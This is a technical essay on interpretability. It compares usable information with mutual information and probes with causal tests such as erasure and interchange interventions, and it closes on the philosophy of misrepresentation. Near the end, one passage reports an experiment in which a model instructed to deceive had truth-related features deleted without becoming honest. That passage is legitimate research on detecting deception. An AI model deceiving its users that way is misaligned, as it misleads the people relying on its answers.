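In network A, one unit holds $K$ and the other holds $Y$ XOR $K$, so $Y$ is 0 when the units agree and 1 when they differ. Suppose the family consists of linear probes that turn a score $s = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + b$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that $Y$ is 1. A good probe would give low scores to the states 00 and 11 and high scores to 01 and 10. But whatever the weights,

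$$s_{00} + s_{11} = s_{01} + s_{10},$$

because both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. The two pairs of states therefore have the same average score, $m$. The loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores out around $m$ cannot lower the average loss, which is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log_2(1+e^{m}) + \log_2(1+e^{-m})\big] \ge 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Guessing $Y$ without the activations also has an expected log loss of 1 bit, so A has 0 bits of usable information about $Y$ for these probes. In network B, a linear probe can learn to give 90% probability to the value it reads, which yields the full 0.531 bits. A therefore has more mutual information with $Y$ than B does, but less usable information for these probes.

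A linear rule can do better than chance even when the score is 0 bits. The rule "answer 1 if either of A's units is 1" is right in three cases out of four. The probes above still score 0 bits because their loss on the fourth state at least cancels any gain on the other three. Another family of decoders could apply a linear threshold and then choose a probability for each side of it. The best probability that $Y$ is 1 is 2/3 after the answer "1" and 0 after the answer "0". These decoders extract 0.311 bits from A, so "0 bits for linear decoders" is incomplete unless the interpreter also says how the decoders turn a weighted sum into probabilities.

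A two-layer probe recovers all the information about $Y$. Its first layer computes $\max(0, u_1+u_2)$ and $\max(0, u_1+u_2-1)$, and subtracting twice the second number from the first gives $Y$. As the probe's final weights grow, its loss approaches 0.

| Decoders in the family | Bits about $Y$ in A | Bits about $Y$ in B |
|---|---|---|
| Every function (mutual information) | 1 | 0.531 |
| Linear probes with a logistic output | 0 | 0.531 |
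| Linear threshold, then any two probabilities | 0.311 | 0.531 |
| Two-layer probes | 1 | 0.531 |

These figures are averages over inputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", also gives a version for single cases. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best decoder gives to the true value after reading the state, and subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the best blind guess gives to that value. Reading B's unit gains $\log_2(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.848$ bits when the unit matches $Y$ and loses $\log_2(0.5/0.1) \approx 2.322$ bits when it doesn't, so in the second case ignoring the unit would have been better. Weighting the gain by 90% and the loss by 10% gives an average of 0.531 bits again.

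### Processing can create usable information

A linear probe extracts nothing from network A's two units, but 1 bit from the next layer, which holds $Y$ itself. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase in mutual information, but usable information can grow because the network has done work that the probe could not do. Decryption has the same effect. If $t$ is the decryption procedure, $X$ is the encrypted message and $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of ordinary language-processing functions, then

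$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X)\to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) \approx 0.$$

Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage for describing deep networks, since an image's pixels carry at least as much mutual information about its label as any later layer does. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced linear probes, Alain and Bengio found that the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly from layer to layer. They attributed the trend to the last layer, where training forces the classes to be linearly separable. A feature that the network does not have to output need not follow this trend. Linear classifiers for truth did worse on the later layers of Llama-3-8B, so on this view those layers had less information about truth for linear decoders, even if they had lost no mutual information.

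Xu and colleagues tested the measure of usable information on 20-frame videos of two moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and an algorithm that relied on mutual information could not have put the frames in order. For a neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel, frames close together in time were more useful for predicting each other. An algorithm based on usable information could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. In a version with random motion, it recovered the whole order.

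Usable information also depends on direction. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. Cryptographers call a function *one-way* if it is easy to compute and hard to reverse. If $g$ is such a function and $\mathcal{V}$ contains everything computable in polynomial time (in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), then

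$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to g(X)) \gg I_{\mathcal{V}}(g(X)\to X).$$

Mutual information would be the same in both directions. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observed a similar gap in a trained model. They updated a row of 0s and 1s using a simple rule that researchers believe is one-way. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but not when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

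### Estimating it from samples

An interpreter has a finite sample of states and labels, and must estimate from it how well the best decoder would do on all the inputs she is interested in. Xu and colleagues proved a guarantee for this. Let $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the usable information computed on $N$ independent samples with whichever decoders fit those samples best. Suppose also that the logarithms of all the probabilities that decoders in the family return lie between $-B$ and $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

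$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the set of functions that give the decoders' log-probabilities for the true labels. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the set's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely its functions can match random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. A family that matches random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the sample. This term typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the other term does. A larger family can capture more patterns, but it also makes the first term larger.

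The guarantee can be loose in practice. If $B$ is 5, so that no decoder gives a true label a probability below about 0.7%, then with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence the second term alone is 0.27 in natural units, or 0.39 bits. That is large for a feature with at most 1 bit of entropy. A million samples would reduce it to 0.04 bits. The interpreter must also cap the size of a probe's weights, since unlimited weights would allow probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The theorem applies to the decoders that fit the sample best, which training may fail to find.

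According to Xu and colleagues, estimators of mutual information for high-dimensional data have worse problems. The estimate from one popular method can never exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at a time, even when the true value is higher. The variance of another method's estimate grows at least exponentially with the true value.

### The cost of finding the decoder

The RSA example depends on which decoders the interpreter leaves out. A program with the private key built in would decrypt the messages quickly. If the family contained that program, the encrypted messages would have as much usable information as the original text, because the definition uses the best decoder in the family even if nobody could find it. Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information because a limit on the family restricts how long a decoder takes to run, but not how long it would take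 to find. The best decoder may therefore resemble a model with unlimited training data, far from anything researchers use. Pimentel and colleagues blamed their odd result in Turkish on a shortage of training data, which the definition of usable information does not account for.

Finzi and colleagues prefer a single limit on the time for training and running a model together. They also want to measure what an observer has to learn, whereas the losses in Xu and colleagues' theory measure only what remains unpredictable. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they consider the programs that can assign probabilities to the data and generate samples within the limit, and choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

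$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

$|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the chosen program, they call the length *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", and the other term *time-bounded entropy*. A repeating string of 0s and 1s has little of either, because a short program predicts it. Random coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a short one that gives even odds to every toss.

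A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string of $k$ bits into a longer one of $n$ bits that looks like coin tosses to every polynomial-time observer. The output's Shannon entropy is at most $k$ bits, but Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy for such observers is close to $n$. A deterministic program can therefore create uncertainty for a limited observer, just as decryption can create usable information.

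To look for structure as well as randomness, they started from random rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and updated each row 48 times with a rule that sets each cell's new value from its current value and its neighbours'. They trained language models to predict the final row from the initial one. With rule 15, the models soon predicted it perfectly. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, the models' predictions kept improving, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

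An observer with more computing power can find less structure. In a further experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the models' computing power, probably because they learned more of the patterns that travel across the row and collide. Above a certain compute budget, a model that applied the rule one update at a time became the better choice, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Applying the rule repeatedly takes more computation than recognising the patterns, but the program is shorter. Finzi and colleagues think such reversals are uncommon in natural data.

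They measured datasets rather than internal states, but their definition has a version for predicting one variable from another. If an interpreter applied that version to a state and a feature, a probe would be penalized for its length as well as its errors, which is relevant to how strong a probe should be.

### Linear decodability as "explicit" information

Neuroscientists often call information in a brain area *explicit* if a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can recover it. They treat this linear decoder as a stand-in for the next stage of processing, assuming that a downstream neuron adds up its inputs in roughly this way. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* used linear classifiers to estimate what downstream neurons could decode about objects from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual system. As *Representational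 untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* explains, the boundaries between different objects are "tangled" in the activity of the retina and the primary visual cortex, and no weighted sum separates the objects well. A weighted sum can separate them in inferior temporal cortex. This requires responses that change with the object and also tolerate changes in other things. Linear decoders are also practical, because fitting a more complicated decoder can require more data than an experiment provides.

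Baker and colleagues raise two objections to using linear decoding as the stand-in. It may be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions of their inputs. In Network A, for example, the next layer decodes $Y$ easily, but a logistic linear probe can't decode it at all. Linear decoding may also be too generous, because a probe can use every neuron in the recording, while a neuron receives input from relatively few others. Suppose one neuron's activity tracks a feature, and rotating the axes spreads that signal over thousands of neurons. A linear probe does equally well before and after the rotation, but perhaps no downstream neuron has the connections to collect the signal. The second objection has less force for artificial layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, but the first still applies because those units usually compute nonlinear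 functions.

A decoder that is complicated and specialised enough can recognise objects from the retina's signals, and each person's brain contains such a decoder for that person's own retina. Baker and colleagues suggest that a retina might therefore represent the identity of objects for its owner, but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power. They compare it to an encrypted file, which could represent its contents only for someone with the key and the means to use it. An interpreter who trains a linear probe on recordings from the retina is in the eavesdropper's position. If the probe fails to identify objects, this shows how little she can get from the signals with that probe, but the owner may still recognise every object in view.

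Claims that information is absent also depend on the decoder. Engineers sometimes train a network to produce states from which an opposing network cannot predict a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, so that later decisions cannot depend on it. Xu and colleagues tested such states on three standard datasets. The methods worked well against the family of networks used as opponents in training, but other families could still extract the attribute. The claim that these states contain no information about the attribute would therefore be true only relative to the family used in training.

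### Defining a representation by its readout

Usable information measures how much a family of decoders can extract on average. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, instead fix a single decoder and use its output to define what each state represents. If $\pi$ is the decoder, which they call a *readout*, then a state $h$ represents $s$ exactly when

$$\pi(h) = s.$$

What a state represents doesn't depend on what caused it. If a person sees a rope but reports a snake, and her report is the readout, the state in her visual cortex represents a snake. A state in a dream can represent a dog though no dog is present. Onoo and colleagues identify the rope case as a mistake by comparing the readout $\pi(h)$ of the state $h$ with a reference mapping $\bar{\pi}$, which gives the correct answer for each input $x$. The state misrepresents when $\pi(h) \ne \bar{\pi}(x)$.

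They also require the readout to be right on at least two inputs with different correct answers, which excludes a readout that gives the same answer to everything. This condition is weak, because a readout that got only those two inputs right would still qualify, and every other state would count as a misrepresentation rather than as evidence of a bad readout. The interpreter also supplies the reference mapping, so she decides what counts as a mistake.

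In their experiments, the readout was a search for the input whose internal state was closest to the given one. They added noise to the internal states of image and language models and checked whether the search could recover the original input. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, it recovered images almost exactly even when the noisy state's correlation with the original was only 0.3. Results were similar in the lower layers of BERT. In GPT-2, recovery was better than chance but far from complete. Under this definition, many different states can therefore represent the same input, including states that no input would produce.

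Onoo and colleagues call the extent of this region the *representation size*. In VGG19 it was larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, though they compared only eight of each. For images of random noise it was zero. The image searches may have contributed to this result, because they could include a component that suppresses fine-grained artefacts, and random noise is largely fine-grained. The search also runs the network repeatedly to compare candidate inputs, which the network never does when it classifies an image. Its success shows what someone with a copy of the network could recover, which the network's own later layers may not use.

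## The view that the network itself must use the information

A probe is a decoder that a researcher adds to a network, and the network runs just as well without it. If she wants to explain the network's behavior by saying that a state carries information, the relevant decoder is the network's own later layers, which turn the state into an output. A probe may recover the tense of a sentence from a state almost perfectly, but if the later layers would give the same output whatever the state held about tense, that information does not help explain the output.

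Some neuroscientists build this condition into their definition of representation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, say that a pattern of neural activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. They add that most decoders run in the wrong direction to be models of the brain, because they map activity back to the picture that caused it, whereas the brain's later stages map it onward to a movement. Decoders can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. A linear decoder that only has to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog should succeed even on the retina, because the two photographs produce different patterns there.

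### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often treat a decoder's ability to recover information from a pattern of brain activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this the *decoder's dictum* and argue that it is false.

People who rely on the dictum reject powerful nonlinear decoders, which might find information that the brain could not exploit, and accept only linear ones as a stand-in for the brain's own. Ritchie and colleagues reply that two decoders of the same form can rely on different information. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy", because training makes a classifier exploit any difference between the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

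The accuracy with which a feature can be decoded from a brain area can be a poor guide to how strongly that area represents it. Most cells in V5/MT+, a visual area specialised for motion, respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) are sensitive to motion. Yet when researchers decoded motion from brain scans, they reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Decoders can also miss information that an area represents. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, but a decoder applied to scans of the same areas could not recover it.

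Part of the problem is that the scanner averages over a great many neurons. Researchers who study artificial networks avoid this because they can record every unit exactly. But the classifier is still a problem for them, because a linear probe with thousands of units to draw on may find a weighted sum that separates its labels even if nothing in the next layer computes anything similar.

Ritchie and colleagues want to replace the dictum with a test that involves behaviour, because behaviour depends on how the brain decodes its own signals. They ask for a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the brain's states, not just a correlation between decoding accuracy and behaviour, since a region may hold information in a format that other regions must convert before anything can use it. In one such model, people decide faster when the evidence lies further from the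 boundary between two answers. In two studies of people sorting objects into categories, brain states further from a linear classifier's boundary were associated with faster responses. This suggests that the classifier used something close to the brain's own format, though Ritchie and colleagues do not think such results settle what the brain represents.

This evidence is still correlational, but researchers can get stronger evidence from an artificial network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that such a network is a completely closed and controlled system, in which an experimenter can change any internal state and observe the effects.

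### Erasing what a probe finds

If a network uses a property for a task, then removing the property from its internal states should make it worse at the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the states.
2. Delete from every state the directions that the probe reads. If $W$ holds the probe's weights, this means multiplying each state $h$ by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $WPh = 0$.
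3. Train a new probe on the altered states, delete the directions it reads, and continue until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states to the rest of the network and compare its performance with the original.

Deleting any direction might hurt the network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. They then gave the network the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained its last step. If performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

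They applied the procedure to the states in BERT's final layer. The only step after that layer is predicting the word at each position, which BERT did with 94% accuracy when the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
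| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries easily, but erasing the boundaries did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing the part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than the random deletion did. In a separate test that hid the word to be predicted, BERT without the part of speech often put nouns and verbs where function words belonged, predicting "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of". With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across the six properties they studied between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe's high accuracy does not guarantee that the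 network uses the information.

"Unused" here means unused by the final step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had already used the phrase boundaries. When they hid the word to be predicted and erased the boundaries from one layer at a time, erasure in the middle layers did reduce accuracy somewhat. Anyone who claims that a network uses information therefore has to specify where the state ends and the network's own decoder begins. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same point about the brain, where the processing between two regions is decoding to someone who studies the earlier region and encoding to someone who studies the later one.

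### Swapping states between inputs

Erasure can show that a network depends on something in a state, but not that the state plays the role of the feature in the computation. To test for that role, Geiger and colleagues use an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the state from one input with the corresponding part from another. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the *base* is the input whose computation continues after the replacement, and the *source* is the input that supplies the new part.

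Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum at a location $L$, and then adds the third. A researcher runs the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. She then runs it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and copies the values at $L$. Finally, she runs the base input again, replacing the values at $L$ with the copied ones. If $L$ holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now output $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$.

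In general, the hypothesis is a small algorithm $C$ with a variable $V$, and the researcher aligns $V$ with a location $L$ in the network $N$. She sets $V$ in the algorithm, and $L$ in the network, to the value it takes on the source $s$, and lets both continue with the base $b$. The hypothesis predicts that for every pair of inputs

$$C^{V\leftarrow s}(b) = N^{L\leftarrow s}(b).$$

A pair is a weak test if the algorithm gives the same answer with and without the swap, because even swapping a location that does nothing will match the prediction. Geiger and colleagues therefore give special attention to *impactful* pairs, for which the swap changes the algorithm's answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats activation patching, a widely used technique for copying internal states from one run of a network into another, as a form of interchange intervention.

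The two small networks show how the test works. In network A, one unit holds $K$, the other holds $Y$ XOR $K$, and the output is $Y$. The base has $Y=0$ and $K=0$, so its state is (0, 0), and both sources have $Y=1$. If the swapped units hold $Y$, replacing their values in the base with those from either source should change the output from 0 to 1.

| Source | Its state | Output after swapping both units | After swapping only the XOR unit | After swapping only the $K$ unit |
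|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y=1$, $K=0$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $Y=1$, $K=1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping both units always transfers $Y$, so it gives the predicted output for all eight impactful pairs. Swapping either unit alone does so for only four, depending on the keys. Each unit therefore affects the output, but neither isolates $Y$. The XOR unit does pass the test if the hypothesis is instead that the network stores $Y$ XOR $K$ and then combines it with $K$. An interchange intervention thus supports a claim about a unit's role in a particular algorithm, which someone has to propose.

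The success of the double swap is weak evidence about where this network stores $Y$, because the two units make up the whole layer. In any network without a path around a layer, replacing the layer's entire state transfers the source's output. The failures of the single swaps show that this network stores $Y$ only in the pair.

The test also helps determine which feature the pair represents. The pair carries 1 bit of information about $Y$ and 1 bit about $K$, so mutual information gives no reason to prefer either. But swapping both units leaves the output unchanged when the source has the same $Y$ as the base and a different $K$, and flips it when the source has the same $K$ and a different $Y$. The next layer therefore takes $Y$ from the pair.

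Swapping the unit $U$ in network B changes nothing, because the output does not depend on $U$. The restriction to impactful pairs matters because B might still output $Y$ without using $U$. Its output would then match the prediction whenever base and source have the same $Y$, but fail to match it on every impactful pair. A linear probe with a logistic output extracts 0.531 bits about $Y$ from B and none from A, so the probe and the causal test give opposite results for these two networks.

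Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a version of BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways, and BERT got 88% of the test cases right. The proposed algorithm uses the relations between matching words to work out those between matching phrases, and then between whole sentences. For each phrase, the researchers took 1,000 examples that BERT had judged correctly and applied the method to all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location.

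For the relation between the two object phrases, such as "no bread" and "some bread", probes succeeded at nearly every location. Interventions succeeded at only a few, and even at the best one, in the fourth layer at the token for the object's adjective, the match was partial. Geiger and colleagues searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in either direction, gave the predicted output, and their conclusions apply only to that set. Choosing the best location and the largest set favours the hypothesis. However, the same procedure found much smaller sets in an LSTM, an older kind of network, which had scored only 46% on the task.

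They matched variables to locations directly. More elaborate *alignment maps*, which pair each variable with the part of a state that represents it, might make such tests too easy to pass.

### Information that a task does not need

A network can also retain information that was useless to it throughout training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs from the unfiltered dataset, then probed both groups for tense using past-tense and present-tense sentences.

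The probes detected tense about equally well whether or not training had made it useless. For one type of network, they reached 82.8% accuracy when it had and 82.9% when it had not, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word vectors (a list of numbers for each word) that the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. The inference task had contributed little to the 80% figures, so they are poor evidence of what the task requires.

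They then built a controlled task in which networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Half the strings, chosen at random, also contained a *c*. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probes' accuracy was lower for networks with smaller internal states, so a network may be more likely to keep irrelevant information when it has room for it.

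These experiments concern what a task requires, which is a separate question from whether a probe has found what the network uses. A probe may find only part of what the network uses. Tiwari and colleagues started with a probe direction that distinguished true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's states with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting the whole direction from the state flipped 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers, so the direction affects the model's behaviour, but most answers did not change.

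They next asked which dictionary features produce this effect. Deleting the 16 features that point most nearly along the probe's direction flipped only 6.8% of answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high on both of their lists, for alignment with the probe and for the model's sensitivity, flipped 12.1%. The size of the change does not explain the difference, because the most aligned features made up more than twice as much of the state as the second set, and deleting them moved the probe's reading about three times as far.

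Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a dictionary feature is present, and a feature that points exactly along the probe's direction can do little if it hardly ever appears. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, deleting them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as deleting the whole direction. The probe did contain usable evidence about what drives the model, but not in its weights alone. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn of a related problem in brain data, where a decoder may give a large weight to a measurement that contains only noise, because subtracting it cancels the noise in another measurement.

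The flips also went mostly in one direction. In a run of 800 statements, with the model instructed to deceive, deleting the 16 doubly ranked features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence the answer, but removing them did not make the model honest, and the experiment does not show that they are the mechanism of deception.

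### Damage and backups

Causal tests can err in both directions. Erasure may remove more than the researcher intended. To erase the grammatical relations between words from BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions instead still lowered it to 12%. Giving back the correct grammatical labels restored accuracy only to 74%. Most of the fall is therefore not evidence about grammatical relations in particular.

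Removing a feature from a network sometimes unavoidably removes other information too. Someone who removes every trace of $Y$ from network A cannot keep both $K$ and $Y$ XOR $K$, because anyone who has both can compute $Y$.

Backups can cause the opposite error, in which a researcher concludes that a network doesn't use information that it does use. Imagine a network with two units that both hold $Y$ and an output equal to the larger of them. Setting only one unit to 0 doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the network uses neither. Setting both to 0 makes the output 0 every time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases. When researchers disable attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer, later components partly compensate,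 by an amount that varies from input to input. In mice preparing a movement, silencing a motor area in one half of the brain disturbs its activity only briefly, apparently because the other half restores it. When experimenters silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due.

A sudden intervention can also exaggerate a component's role. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Silencing the region abruptly impairs a bird's singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to it soon recover their song. The abrupt silencing seems to disturb other circuits that can work without the region. An artificial network has no time to recover during an experiment, so a large effect may likewise come from disrupting later layers.

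### Linear erasure and the return of the decoder

Deleting fewer directions reduces the damage, and *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change that removes a feature from the reach of linear probes. Its condition is that the state and the feature have zero covariance. For a feature with two values, this means that the average state is the same for both. If the researcher knows the feature's value for every state, the formula is

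$$h' = h - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)(Y - p),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average states when $Y$ is 1 and 0, and $p$ is the share of inputs on which $Y$ is 1. It moves each group of states so that both have the overall average.

After this change, every weighted sum of the units has the same average in both groups. As with network A, spreading the scores around that average cannot lower a linear probe's log loss, so no linear probe can beat the best blind guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this property *linear guardedness*. It also notes that the version of *LEACE* that works without labels removes at most one direction for a two-valued feature, after rescaling the state so that its directions are uncorrelated and equally variable. Elazar and colleagues' procedure deleted 36 directions for the start of a phrase, which is also a two-valued feature.

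But the guarantee covers only linear probes. In network A, neither unit is correlated with $Y$, so the covariance is already zero and LEACE leaves the state unchanged. The network still outputs $Y$ without error. A researcher who thought she had erased $Y$ would see no change in behaviour and conclude that the network does not use $Y$, even though computing $Y$ is all it does. Elazar and colleagues' procedure has the same limitation. They say that if a probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the information, which is false of A when the probe is linear.

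Even a single unit can still carry information about $Y$ after linear erasure. Suppose a unit is always 0 when $Y$ is 0, and when $Y$ is 1 it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Its average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE again changes nothing. But if the two values of $Y$ are equally common, predicting that $Y$ is 1 whenever the unit exceeds 0.5 is right 95% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal, if one measures how well the score ranks pairs of cases.

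Because the later layers of a network are not linear probes, information can be called erased only relative to some family of decoders, as was true of "usable". Linear erasure is a fairly good match for the last step of BERT, which predicts words from weighted sums of the final state, but a poor match for earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased the part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Later layers had recovered most of what the probes needed from what the erasure left. If erasing a property in a middle layer has no effect on behaviour, the network may not use the property, or later layers may have restored it.

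Interchange interventions avoid this problem because they swap whole states or units, so they don't need a probe to find the information. But the researcher must already have a hypothesis about the algorithm and know where in the network to look.

### What a network could do with unused information

Critics of the view reply that unused information can still matter. A state that does not affect the network's current output may become important under a different prompt or after further training. Ravichander and colleagues reject probes as evidence of how a network does its task, but still think they are useful when other systems will use its internal states, because those systems may use information that the original network did not.

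Even without further training, a network can use information on some inputs and not on others. In BERT's final layer, erasing information about where phrases end did no harm when the word to be predicted was visible. When the word was hidden, the same kind of erasure reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 57.3%. The difference is small, but the effect of an erasure on one sort of input evidently doesn't determine its effect on another.

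A defender of the use criterion can accept all this and say that "could use" is a different claim, which can be tested by changing the prompt or continuing the training and then intervening again. That test is still needed when a decoder succeeds. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained small transformers on modular addition and saved copies along the way. He continued training each copy with and without a brief increase in the penalty on large weights, and compared the errors 500 steps later. Fifteen measurements of the weights, internal states and gradients helped predict how a copy's response would differ from the average for its own training run. They also seemed to help find copies from separate runs that would respond alike, improving the results by 16.1% over using only the size of the weights and the current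 error. But when Truong shuffled the additional information between runs, 30% of the shuffled versions did as well or better.

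## The view that carrying information is not enough: specificity, function and error

Suppose a network sorts photographs into those with a face and those without. One of its units switches on for every face, but also for electrical outlets, whose slots look like eyes and a mouth. If a researcher switches the unit off, the network's answer changes from "face" to "no face". The unit carries information about faces and the network uses that information, so the unit passes both the statistical and the causal tests. Neither test settles whether the unit, when it switches on for an outlet, misrepresents the photograph as showing a face or correctly represents it as showing a face or an outlet.

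According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. On this view, a unit represents a feature only if something determines when the unit is wrong. Correlation and use don't seem to determine that.

### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in "face or outlet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to Jerry Fodor (1984). Suppose dogs cause a certain brain state, and so do foxes seen in poor light. A theory that derives content from causes then needs a reason to say that the state means "dog" and is sometimes false, rather than "dog or fox" and always true.

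Choosing the content with the most mutual information makes the problem worse. Suppose half of the photographs show faces, a tenth show outlets and the rest show neither. The unit then carries 0.610 bits about whether there is a face, but 0.971 bits about whether there is a face or an outlet. An interpreter who went by mutual information would choose "face or outlet", and the unit would then never be wrong. She could do the same for any state by adding to its content whatever else causes it.

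Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, reply that correlation does allow error. If a state is about whatever it is positively correlated with, it can be about faces and still occur when no face is present. But the unit is also positively correlated with "face or outlet", so its response to an outlet would be wrong if it is about faces and right if it is about "face or outlet". They also identify circumstances in which natural selection leads organisms to form a belief about X rather than about X or Y, which adds facts about selection to the correlation.

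On another reply, a state is about only what causes it under normal conditions. In good light, dogs cause the dog state and foxes do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several difficulties with this reply. A dog in good light also produces an image on the retina, and the reply doesn't explain why the state is about the dog rather than the image. The content could also be "dog in good light". Even if the state means "dog" in good light, we need a further argument that it still means "dog" in fog, where the mistakes happen. The face network raises a simpler difficulty, because outlets switch its unit on even in perfect light.

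Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as models improve, they increasingly match in which inputs produce similar internal states, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such measurements compare patterns of covariance, which cannot fix what a state represents. Two networks that both grouped outlets with faces would match perfectly, and the match would not show whether either was making a mistake.

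### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Neuroscientists face a practical version of the problem when they decide whether a brain area represents faces or something that usually accompanies them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence they use into four kinds. Three of these have information-theoretic measures. For a feature $Y$, a state $Z$ and some other feature $N$, they are

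$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{H(Y)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{H(Z)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1-\frac{I(N;Z\mid Y)}{H(Z\mid Y)}.$$

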